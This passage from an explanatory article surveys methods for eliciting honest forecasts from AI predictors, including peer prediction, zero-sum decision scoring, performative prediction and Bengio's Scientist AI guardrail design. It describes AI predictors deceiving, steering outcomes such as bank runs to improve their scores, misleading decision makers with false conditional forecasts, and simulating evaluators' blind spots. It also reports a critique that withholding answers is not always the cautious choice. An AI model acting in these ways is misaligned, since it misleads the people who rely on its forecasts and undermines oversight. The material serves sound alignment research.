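where x̄ⱼ is the share of respondents who gave answer j, yⱼ is the share this respondent predicted, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The second is a proper scoring rule for the prediction.

Suppose a host asks a hundred wedding guests whether they enjoyed the dinner. All of them predict that 20% will say no, and 40% do. The first part of the score is then log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 for "no" and log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 for "yes", so "no" scores higher even though it is the minority answer. In general, honest answers score higher because people treat their own reaction as evidence about everyone else's. A guest who disliked the dinner expects more people to say "no" than the other guests do, and so expects "no" to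 be more common than the group predicts.

The proof assumes a large group that starts from the same prior. It also assumes that the guests' reactions are independent given the overall share who disliked the dinner, but that each reaction is informative about the others when we don't know that share. Even then, honesty is a guest's best strategy only if the others are honest too. Peer prediction, a related method from 2005, scores a report by how well it predicts another respondent's report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that under this method, everyone can score at least as well by giving uninformative answers.

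Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer in view. The second model earns the difference:

log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, then trained it further to prefer high-scoring answers. The further training recovered most of the lost accuracy, with no correct answers in the training data and an expert model of only 135 million parameters. It worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers. The researchers' theorems cover a single model that deviates from honesty, leaving collusion between models as an open problem.

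Mytsyk and colleagues needed only one model because they treated repeated samples from it as the respondents. Using the truth serum as the reward, they cut the rate at which the model changed its answer under user pressure from 23% to 4% and raised its accuracy under that pressure from 80% to 93%. Samples from one model with one prompt are independent in the sense the proof requires, but they all come from the same beliefs. The score therefore rewards the model for reporting what it believes, as Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge, and can't correct false beliefs. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine errors by a DeepSeek model and found that in four cases, all three additional samples repeated the error.

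Using different models is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models share more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models shared some confident errors, though on a small set of questions.

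### A coherent predictor with the wrong target

Consistency checks can expose some of these shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave 15 open models pairs of statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both statements, they share an error that a checker can detect without knowing which number is larger. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are wrong and still consistent. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip. They prove that verdicts alone can't reveal how often it happens, because swapping which statement is true would turn a flip into a correct answer without changing the verdicts. They also note that a system trained to answer such pairs consistently will make nearly all its errors as flips, which the check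 can't detect.

An evaluation simulator can do the same with probabilities. Return to the engineer who judges computer code, and take two functions, A and B, with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Suppose the engineer is a careful reasoner who would call "A is faulty" right exactly when calling "A is correct" wrong, and "both are correct" right only after passing both. The numbers are invented:

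| Question | Honest predictor | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Is A correct? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is A faulty? | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Is B correct? | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Are both correct? | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Is B correct, given that A is? | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Both columns obey all three rules. The simulator gives the probabilities of the engineer's verdicts, and those verdicts follow the same logic as the facts, so its answers fit a single probability distribution. By de Finetti's theorem, no opponent can construct a set of bets that guarantees it a loss, however many more questions of this kind anyone asks. Consistency checks can therefore detect incoherent answers, but they can't show whether a predictor is predicting the facts or the engineer's verdicts.

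A real engineer would be less consistent, and might approve A and B separately but doubt them together. A simulator that copied this would fail the conjunction check. Training it for consistency would remove the contradiction, but could do so by making it simulate a more logical engineer who still can't see the bugs.

Peer prediction can even score simulators higher than honest predictors. Suppose that half of all snippets are correct, and that two honest predictors agree on 80% of them because subtle bugs are hard to judge. With Qiu and colleagues' score and a well-calibrated expert, each honest answer scores 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19, on average. If the engineer passes half of the snippets and two simulators agree on 98% of them, each of their answers scores about 0.60 on average. A single predictor would gain nothing by switching to the engineer's verdicts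 while its peers stayed honest, but predictors that learned from the same engineer's labels might all have switched already.

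## Forecasts about conditions that may never occur, and forecasts that change the outcome

A conditional forecast is a forecast of what happens if some stated condition holds, such as a driver taking the coast road. If the driver takes the motorway instead, they will never learn whether that forecast was right. People choosing between actions usually want a forecast for each action, but they can only score the forecast for the action they take. A forecaster can then sometimes get a better score by influencing the choice than by being accurate.

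### Scoring only the chosen action

Suppose a company can launch product A, which would succeed half the time, or product B, which would succeed one time in ten. It asks a forecaster for both probabilities, launches the product with the higher one, and scores only that forecast, using the Brier score. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.5 and 0.1, the company launches A, and the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.05 for A, the company launches B, and the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false forecast for A is never scored because A never launches. The forecast for B is accurate, so the forecaster's record looks excellent, even though the company's chance of success has fallen from 50% to 10%.

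In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that changing the scoring formula can't solve this for a single forecaster if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast and the formula is symmetric, meaning it treats all outcomes alike. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) explains that symmetry is desirable because an asymmetric formula has to specify which outcomes the decision maker prefers, and people find it very hard to write down their preferences over everything that might happen.

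Decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, have a related problem. Traders forecast the result of each possible action, the decision maker acts on the final forecasts, and all bets on the other actions are void. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast, so they gain most if the decision maker takes the action whose forecast they can correct most. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecasts are a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader says so, the company invests in wind and the trader earns nothing, because the bets on solar are void. But if the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests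 in solar, which the trader considers the worse investment, and the trader can expect a payment for correcting the solar forecast.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a remedy. The decision maker chooses by a lottery that gives each action a some probability πₐ, and divides the score for the chosen action by πₐ. If L(pₐ) is the expected loss from reporting pₐ for action a, the forecaster's total expected loss is

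Σ πₐ × L(pₐ)/πₐ = Σ L(pₐ)

The action probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by making one action more likely. Each L(pₐ) is lowest when the forecaster reports the real probability, so honest reports minimize the total. In the example, honest reports give a total of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 whatever the lottery's odds. Reporting 0.05 for A adds (0.05 − 0.5)², or about 0.20, even if the company responds by choosing B with 99% probability.

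Gibbs and colleagues weighted the errors in their spot checks in the same way. Chen and colleagues (2014) compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant is unlikely to grade, unless it counts for correspondingly more when the assistant does grade it.

The lottery must give every action some chance. If two forecasters disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never take, any given report earns them the same expected score. The same report is therefore best for both, although their honest reports would differ. Chen and colleagues use this argument to prove that no scoring formula makes honesty the only best strategy if some action has no chance of being chosen.

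If the company prefers A but gives B a 1% chance of being chosen, the direct effect is to lower its chance of success by 0.01 × 0.4, or only 0.4 percentage points. That would be a reasonable loss to accept for honest forecasts about products, but a 1% risk would be much too high if B were a treatment that doctors expected to kill the patient.

The scores also become very noisy. When the lottery picks B, the company multiplies the loss by 100, so an honest forecast of 0.1 receives a loss of 1 if the product fails and 81 if it succeeds. The average total is still 0.34, but its standard deviation is about 2.6, compared with about 0.4 when the lottery is even. The company would need about 46 times as many decisions to measure the average as precisely. If the scores are payments, a market that would otherwise owe at most $1,000 on B needs a budget of $100,000, and the required budget grows without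 limit as the chance of picking B approaches zero.

Forecasters also have to believe that the decision maker will follow the lottery's result. Chen and colleagues doubt this in their own example, in which a project manager must sometimes hire the slower of two developers. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a market with the same expected payoffs by trading securities, which may be more familiar to traders.

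A decision maker who wants to avoid lotteries can ask one expert for a recommendation and pay the expert a share of the profit. The expert then wants the same outcome as the decision maker, who can safely follow the advice every time. But this works only if the decision maker can say how good each outcome is, and it produces no forecasts for actions the expert didn't recommend.

### Competing predictors

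Hudson avoids the lottery by scoring two or more predictors against each other. With two predictors, each one's score is the other's loss minus its own, so the scores always add up to zero. An action that is easy to predict no longer raises a predictor's score, because it lowers both losses equally. If both predictors are honest, both score 0 whether the company launches A or B.

The company also needs a rule for combining the forecasts, and in Hudson's main version it uses the more favorable forecast for each action. Suppose one predictor reports 0.05 for A and the other reports 0.5. The company still launches A, and the first predictor's expected loss to the second is about 0.20. If both report 0.05, either one can gain that amount in expectation by reporting the true probability instead. Overstating B's probability fails too, because a predictor that reports 0.9 gets B launched and then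 has an expected loss of 0.64 to a rival that reported 0.1.

Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its own report, the company takes its best action and every predictor is honest about that action. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Predictors have little reason to be exact about the other actions, though they have no reason to lie about them. A decision maker that wants accurate forecasts for several actions can choose at random among those it would be willing to take, without risking the terrible ones.

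The proofs rely on the strong assumption that all predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose the company averages the two forecasts, which Hudson proves is also safe for two predictors under that assumption. Both predictors know that A has a 0.5 chance, but only the first knows that B has a 0.1 chance. The second believes it is 0.4. If the first is honest, the company launches A and both score 0. If the first reports 0 for A and 0.12 for B, the averages are 0.25 and 0.26, so the company launches B. The first predictor then expects to win about 0.09, because it knows more about B than its rival does. Believing the more favorable forecast would block this trick, but the company would then act on the mistakes of whichever predictor was too optimistic.

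Hudson tested the method in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for the effect of their forecasts on the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the models became very accurate about whichever action the simulated decision maker took but less accurate across all eight actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. In one version, the two competing forecasts came from the same model with different parts switched off at random. This gave some evidence that the method tolerates disagreement, but it didn't test predictors with very different information.

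A condition may also be too vague to keep the forecast from affecting the outcome. If a professor asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, the forecast may still influence what they order. A low forecast might lead them to choose a cheap dish and not enjoy it. Conditions can include more detail, such as the meal, and Hudson shows that the number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. The professor could choose among a thousand meals in about ten comparisons by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other.

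### Learning from past choices

An honest forecaster can still give bad advice if it learned from decisions that people made for their own reasons. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that a condition is also evidence of what happened before it. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. When the real reasons for past choices are missing from its training data, a predictor can treat a choice as the cause of something that was already there, as if digging put treasure in the ground.

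Suppose a hospital has treated 2,000 patients, half of them strong and half frail, with either surgery or a drug. Surgeons preferred to operate on patients who looked strong, but nobody recorded who did. With invented numbers:

| Treatment | Strong patients who survived | Frail patients who survived | Survival rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 810 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 86% |
| Drug | 95 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 63.5% |

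The drug is better for both groups, but the recorded survival rate is more than 20 percentage points higher for surgery. A predictor given only the treatment gets the best possible Brier score by reporting survival probabilities of 0.86 for surgery and 0.635 for the drug. Tests on held-back records would confirm both numbers. If the hospital then operated on everyone, 70% would survive, compared with 77.5% if everyone got the drug.

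A proper scoring rule rewards the predictor for honestly reporting the survival rate among patients whom surgeons chose to operate on, but the hospital wants to know what surgery would do for the next patient. The two are equal if the hospital assigns treatments at random, because strong patients are then no more likely than frail ones to get surgery. Random assignment therefore both removes the predictor's reason to lie and makes the recorded outcomes show the effect of the treatment.

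Earlier decisions can also determine which outcomes are recorded. This is known as the selective labels problem. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 100 applicants have no credit history. A loan officer interviews them all, lends to the 20 who make the best impression, and 18 of those repay. The bank's files contain no notes on the interviews, so a predictor trained on those files will predict a 90% chance of repayment for anyone without a credit history. But nobody knows what the other 80 would have done. If half of them would have repaid, the true rate for all 100 is 58%, and the data alone are consistent with any rate from 18% to 98%.

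More loans chosen in the same way would not narrow that range much. The bank could instead lend to 10 of the 80 at random and count each result eight times, since each stands for eight applicants, but it would probably lose money on some of those loans. The predictor can do without these random loans if it has all the information the loan officer had and the officer accepted at least a few applicants of every kind. The bank often can't check this, because loan officers rarely record their impressions from interviews.

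### Forecasts that make themselves true

A published forecast can influence everyone who reads it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for this in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of credit scoring, where customers change their finances to improve their scores until the model's predictions stop working.

Let f(p) be the probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast p. A fixed point is a forecast for which f(p) = p, so it is still correct after people have read it. Some situations have no fixed point. Suppose the probability of a jam on a bridge is 0.8 if a traffic app's forecast is below 0.5, but drops to 0.1 if the forecast is 0.5 or higher, because drivers stay away. Then every forecast the app could publish is wrong. If f has no jumps, at least one fixed point exists.

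There can also be several fixed points. Suppose a bank run has a probability of 0.2 if the published forecast is below one half, and 0.95 otherwise because the forecast frightens depositors. If a newspaper published a predictor's forecast of either 0.2 or 0.95, the forecast would match the resulting probability of a run. But the expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the first and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. A predictor that chooses its forecast to get the best expected score will therefore publish 0.95, even though publishing 0.2 would probably have avoided a run.

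In this example, the best-scoring forecast is at least accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that it usually isn't. They use a bank run in which the probability changes smoothly with the forecast:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected loss of 0.09. But publishing 1.0 makes the run 94.6% likely and has an expected loss of 0.054, so a predictor gets the best score by causing the run and overstating how likely it is.

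The reason is visible in the formula for the expected loss, which is now f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))². The second term measures the inaccuracy of the forecast and is zero at a fixed point. If the predictor moves slightly away from that point, the second term grows only with the square of the step, while the first usually changes in proportion to the step. A small exaggeration therefore gains more from making the outcome predictable than it loses in accuracy. Unless the best forecast is 0 or 1, it satisfies

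p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

where f′(p) is the rate at which the real probability moves with the forecast. Suppose the honest forecast is 0.7, and each percentage point added to the forecast adds 0.2 points to the real probability. The best-scoring forecast is then about 0.77, although the real probability after publication is about 0.71. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring report was at an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

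For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that can make the error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But these rules penalize an error of the same size vastly more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near 2/3 and only a few cents near 1/2. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even where the rules work, they favor the highest or lowest of several fixed points, so they could still reward the forecast that causes the bank run.

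### Which training methods reward steering

So far we have assumed that the predictor chooses its forecast by considering how publication would affect its score. Many training methods don't reward this. In ordinary training on past data, the outcomes are fixed before the model makes its forecast. For a forecast p and a recorded outcome y, training adjusts the model using the slope of (p − y)² with respect to p. That slope is 2(p − y), which doesn't depend on whether p could have changed y. Such training therefore rewards accurate forecasts of the recorded outcomes, not steering.

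If the developers keep training after release, the new outcomes do respond to the forecasts. Ordinary gradient descent still treats each outcome as given once it has arrived, so the average slope is 2(p − f(p)), which is zero exactly at a fixed point. A method that follows the slope of the total expected loss, including the effect of publication, uses

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

The second term is the reward for steering. In the smooth bank run, the first term is zero at p = 0.9, but the second is about −0.5, so raising the forecast toward 1 reduces the loss. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, policy gradients, a common family of reinforcement learning methods, would include this term if developers used them to optimize the score of published forecasts.

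Perdomo and colleagues had studied a simpler process in which developers repeatedly retrain a model on the data that its last version produced. If people respond weakly enough to the forecasts, this process settles at a stable point, where the model is the best fit to the data it causes. For a predictor that reports probabilities, the stable points are the fixed points of f, because each retraining replaces p with f(p). In the smooth bank run, a predictor that starts below 0.6 ends up at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends up at 0.9. In the traffic example, retraining never settles, because a forecast of 0.8 keeps drivers away, so the next forecast is 0.1 and the jam returns.

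Retraining in this way doesn't favor 0.9 for its better score or avoid it for its harm. If the newspaper starts training its predictor during a panic, the predictor may keep the panic going with honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that people could try to use such predictors only where there is a single fixed point and it is acceptable. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 overview, proposes a matrix that sorts predictors by how strongly they affect their surroundings and how serious the effects are. The matrix might help people decide where to take that risk.

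A predictor may also steer outcomes even though its training never rewarded steering. On past data, a model that reports what will happen behaves exactly like one that picks whichever forecast will score best, because no forecast can change the past. Training scores therefore can't distinguish the two, which is the kind of ambiguity Friedl and colleagues describe. Hudson lists this as one way steering could arise, and adds others. A model might search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. Competition could also select for steering after training. If several newspapers publish forecasts about different banks and readers trust whichever has the best record, a predictor that causes runs will look better than one that publishes 0.2, even if nobody intended to reward steering. Prediction markets are less exposed to this problem if no trader has much influence on the price.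 In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the final prices in such a market are close to fixed points.

Good results on the people a model already serves may also be weak evidence of how well it predicts everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose current and future users both react to its predictions. In the worst case, current users do what the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the app looks accurate in the data its developers have. The researchers prove limits on the resulting error and find a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. They also find that retraining on data the predictions have already distorted can improve these guarantees.

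With Armstrong and O'Rorke's method of hiding some forecasts, the newspaper would learn how likely a run is if nobody reads the forecast, but an editor deciding what to print needs to know how likely it is after people read it. The editor could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one for printing 0.2 and one for printing 0.95, and print whichever number makes a run less likely. But if the editor scores only the forecast for the option the newspaper chooses, the predictor can falsely claim that printing 0.2 would make a run almost certain. The editor then prints 0.95, and the predictor's expected loss falls from 0.16 to 0.0475. Conditional forecasts turn the problem back into a choice between two actions, so the editor would need a lottery or a competing predictor to keep the predictor honest.

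## Training a predictor toward a Bayesian posterior: the Scientist AI proposal

A predictor scored on its published forecasts can gain by forecasting a bank run that the forecast itself causes. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to remove that reward and change what the predictor estimates. His design, the Scientist AI, is the main project of LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares the Scientist AI to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favoring any outcome.

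The predictor is trained toward a posterior, which is the set of probabilities obtained by updating a starting set (the prior) on the data. In 2026 Bengio and other researchers formalized the design and proved a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound depends on conditions that they argue for but have not proved.

The earlier example of the engineer who reviews computer code can show how the parts fit together. Suppose the engineer reads a function that calculates doses for a hospital's insulin pumps and writes, "This function is correct." All the numbers here are invented.

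### From a claim to a probability

Before training, the developers convert every piece of text into a true record, a step called epistemic contextualization. The engineer's remark becomes something like "The engineer wrote in a code review on 3 March: This function is correct." That sentence is true even if the function is faulty, because it records only that the engineer made the claim. The researchers call such records communication acts. The developers use a different wording to mark direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of programs that someone has run as facts. For example, if a tester ran the function for a patient weighing 70 kg and it returned 3.5 units, that result is a fact.

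Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on this text would tend to repeat the claim. A model trained on contextualized data would mostly learn about the people who make the claim. But attribution alone doesn't guarantee this. If a predictor treated a million posts as independent evidence, and each post raised the odds of a flat Earth by 1%, together they would multiply the odds by more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. The predictor also has to learn that the posts have a common origin, which is one reason the records include sources and dates.

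Separating facts from claims takes some judgment. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although it is neither a measurement nor a proof. Somebody has to decide which scientific conclusions are secure enough to be worded as facts. Wording a false conclusion as a fact is worse than including a false claim in a communication act, because the predictor treats facts as certain.

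Whether the function is correct becomes a latent variable, which the predictor has to infer. Suppose half of all functions like this one are correct, and the engineer writes "correct" about 95% of the time for correct functions and 60% of the time for faulty ones. The chance of such a note is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775. Given the note, the probability that the function is correct is 0.475/0.775, or about 0.61. The predictor therefore treats it as certain that the engineer wrote the note, but assigns a probability of about 61% to the function being correct.

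A second model, called the Explainer, proposes other latent statements that might account for the note. One of the statements must always be that the claim itself is true. Here the Explainer might add "The engineer was in a hurry." Suppose half of all reviews are hurried, and the engineer passes 90% of faulty functions when in a hurry and 30% otherwise, which averages to the 60% above. Given the note, the engineer is about 60% likely to have hurried. The function is 51% likely to be correct if the engineer hurried and 76% likely if not, and the weighted average is again 61%.

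This sum is easy to do by hand with two latent statements but impossible to do exactly with millions, so the system samples small sets of statements from the Explainer, has the predictor assign their probabilities, and averages the results. It does this both in training and in use. In training, this also gives the predictor practice with the factual wording in fields where the data contain almost only claims.

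The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call it the generator, accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator evaluates them. That seems right for false statements, but omissions are harder to handle because the estimator can evaluate only the statements it receives.

### Training that ignores consequences

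Write Q(y | x) for the predictor's probability of y given x, and Pₙ(y | x) for the posterior after n records. The training objective J has to satisfy

J(Q) = 0 if Q = Pₙ on every question, and J(Q) > 0 otherwise.

A formula for J would have to meet this requirement, but the researchers do not give a complete formula. Nobody can compute the posterior for a realistic set of records, so developers can't directly measure how far the predictor is from it. They would have to build J from the records and from the rules that probabilities must obey, including those that link the engineer's note, the truth of the claim and whatever else the Explainer proposes.

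The second requirement is consequence-invariant training. No part of training may reward or select a predictor because of the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. A predictor trained only on a fixed set of past records therefore gets no reward for steering events.

The rule covers more than the loss. Developers often save several versions of a model during training and keep the best, but the rule forbids them from choosing the version whose forecasts turned out best after release. If the hospital installs the function and patients are harmed, developers can add that to the records for a later training run, but they can't use it in the current one.

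The predictor still has to answer questions about consequences. Its training includes questions such as "If the system reported 0.61, how likely is it that the hospital would install the function?" Training treats the reported number as imposed from outside, and no training signal flows back through it to favor one report over another. One sufficient arrangement splits the objective into two parts. The first fits explanations to past records. The second uses those explanations to predict future events, and its errors don't change the explanations. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to hypothetical questions such as the hospital one "remains an open problem".

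If publishing a forecast can affect its outcome, software outside the predictor, called the scaffold, chooses which self-consistent forecast to publish. The scaffold follows rules that people can inspect. In the bank run example, it could choose the forecast that makes a run less likely.

The researchers also give a mathematical version of consequence-invariance. Suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step, and publishing a forecast between 25% and 75% makes it the true probability. A predictor could steer the number toward +10 by forecasting "up" as more likely whenever the number is below 10 and "down" as more likely whenever it is above. But if up and down are otherwise equally likely, +10 and −10 are mirror images, and a predictor that treats mirror images alike can't steer toward one of them from both sides. It could still hold the number near zero, which is its own mirror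 image.

Training must treat such futures symmetrically, although an imperfect predictor may not do so at every step. The protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the researchers leave open. A bank run and a quiet day are hardly symmetric, because past records make one much more likely than the other. For the newspaper's predictor, the ban on rewarding consequences probably provides most of the protection.

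### When the system withholds an answer

An honest answer can be dangerous to release. LawZero gives the example of someone asking whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% probability that they would, then a 30% probability that releasing this answer would cause serious harm. The scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

In the formal version, designers describe a harmful event H, and the guardrail compares its log-odds with and without the answer:

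ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the predicted probability of H if the system releases the answer and p₀ is the probability if it releases nothing. The system withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold α.

Suppose the hospital will install the dosing function if the system reports 0.61, but will keep its old software if it gets no answer. The predictor puts the chance of a dangerous dose at 0.4% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. The log odds differ by about 1.39, which exceeds a threshold of α = 1, so the hospital gets no answer. Because the rule compares odds, the same threshold would block an answer that raised a risk from one in a million to three in a million but release one that raised a risk from 50% to 70%. Designers would have to choose α for the particular harm.

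The researchers assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but it isn't if a nurse urgently needs to know whether a dose is lethal. Limiting how much each answer can raise the risk of harm also doesn't limit the total risk. With α = 1, ten answers that each add 0.9 to the log-odds of harm would all pass, but if their effects add up, they multiply the odds by about 8,000. The researchers therefore assume separately that a system guarded by the ideal posterior would keep the total risk within an acceptable limit.

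The same predictor answers the question and estimates the danger of releasing the answer. No one scores its risk estimates after release, so biasing them earns it no reward. But without those scores, a predictor that underestimates harm can keep allowing the release of its own answers until a later training run.

### Epistemic caution

A predictor can be fairly accurate on average and still be sure of things that the data don't support. The researchers define a failure of epistemic caution, for a number ρ between 0 and 1, as either of these:

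- Q is above 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ is below 1 − ρ.
- Q is below ρ/2 while Pₙ is above ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, the predictor fails if it gives more than 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or less than 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1.

| Predictor | Posterior | Failure at ρ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | No |
| 0.94 | 0.60 | No |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | No |

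The third row shows a large error, but it doesn't count because the predictor isn't confident enough. The comparison is also with the posterior, not the truth. If the data are misleading and the posterior gives 0.99 to something false, a predictor that reports 0.99 still counts as cautious.

The proof that caution improves with training uses the fact that the predictor and the posterior differ by more than ρ/2 (here 0.05) in every failure. If training makes differences that large vanishingly rare among the questions people ask, failures become vanishingly rare too. The proof covers only the share of questions on which the predictor fails, so it could still fail on a few that matter a great deal.

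Bengio describes the result as a one-sided form of honesty. The predictor sorts statements into true, false and unknown. With enough data and computing power, people could trust it when it is confident, although it might answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out. This may be enough for a guardrail, since the system can refuse to act whenever it isn't confident that an action is safe.

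Most questions about harm concern uncertain events, so Bengio rephrases them as claims about posterior probability. Nobody can say for certain today whether a patient will receive a dangerous dose, but the claim "the posterior probability of a dangerous dose is below 5%" is already either true or false, because the prior and the records determine the posterior. If the predictor's estimate is normally within 2 percentage points of the posterior, the estimate must be below 3% before people can rely on the 5% limit.

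### The safety bound

Caution in the long run leaves open what happens when training stops short of the posterior, as it always will. The safety bound addresses this. A predictor counts as dangerous if its use, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than the designers' limit for the system as a whole. At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

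If we drew an enormous number of predictors at random, using the same procedure that sets a network's starting parameters, and sorted them into narrow bands by loss, R_shell would be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors in any one band.

If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training can multiply that fraction by no more than 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If training could multiply it by a trillion, the bound would be 1, which offers no protection.

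The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions. In each band, the original fraction is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. Averaging over the bands that training reaches gives the bound. The main question is whether C_bad and R_shell are small.

Bengio illustrates R_shell with the game of Go. If only one move in a hundred is good and a player needs about a hundred good moves to win, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Causing serious harm against people's wishes should likewise take a long series of well-chosen errors. The researchers give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

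The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, and they may well have a common cause. Suppose 1% of predictors have learned to rate a conversation as safe whenever a typical human reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. If such reviewers miss gradual manipulation, this one rule produces all 10,000 errors, and the chance of them all occurring together is 1%. An evaluation simulator follows this kind of rule, so it can cause harm without planning to, by missing the same things as the people it imitates.

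C_bad may be small because training doesn't reward a predictor for causing H. Go programs, by contrast, find winning moves because training rewards wins. But training could favor dangerous predictors by accident if they have some feature that it does favor, such as simplicity. In the coin game, training produced an agent that would run past the coin, though nothing had rewarded it for doing so.

An appendix to the formal account breaks the bound for a single band into four parts:

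exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ)

K measures how well the features that training responds to happen to pick out dangerous predictors, and K₀ measures how much the random starting procedure favors them. N is the number of different error patterns that would produce the harm. The last term measures how rare those patterns are, where d is roughly the number of questions on which predictors can differ and Ψ is how much each question contributes to the term. With K = 100, K₀ = 20, ln N = 50, d = 1,000,000 and Ψ = 0.001, the bound is e⁻⁸³⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶⁰. If Ψ is 0.0001 instead, the bound is e⁷⁰, which is greater than 1 and so doesn't limit the probability at all.

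Ψ can shrink if the harmful errors hardly change the loss, as may well be the case for errors on unchecked questions. To prevent this, the proposal requires the objective to give some minimum weight to questions about harm. But the loss on such a question is supposed to measure distance from the posterior, which nobody can calculate for most of these questions.

They also suggest that developers could test the bound by training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R_shell isn't small, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is. A weaker result holds even if C_bad isn't small. As the predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself.

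### How the argument reaches unchecked questions

The formal account contains real proofs, but most of the steps from checked to unchecked questions are premises:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior treats equally likely futures alike | Proved |
| Confident errors become rare if the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
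| The posterior is the objective's only minimum | Design requirement |
| Future events share mechanisms with past ones | Modeling requirement |
| Factual explanations win because they compress the data | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| Factual wording keeps its intended meaning | Assumed, with an informal argument |
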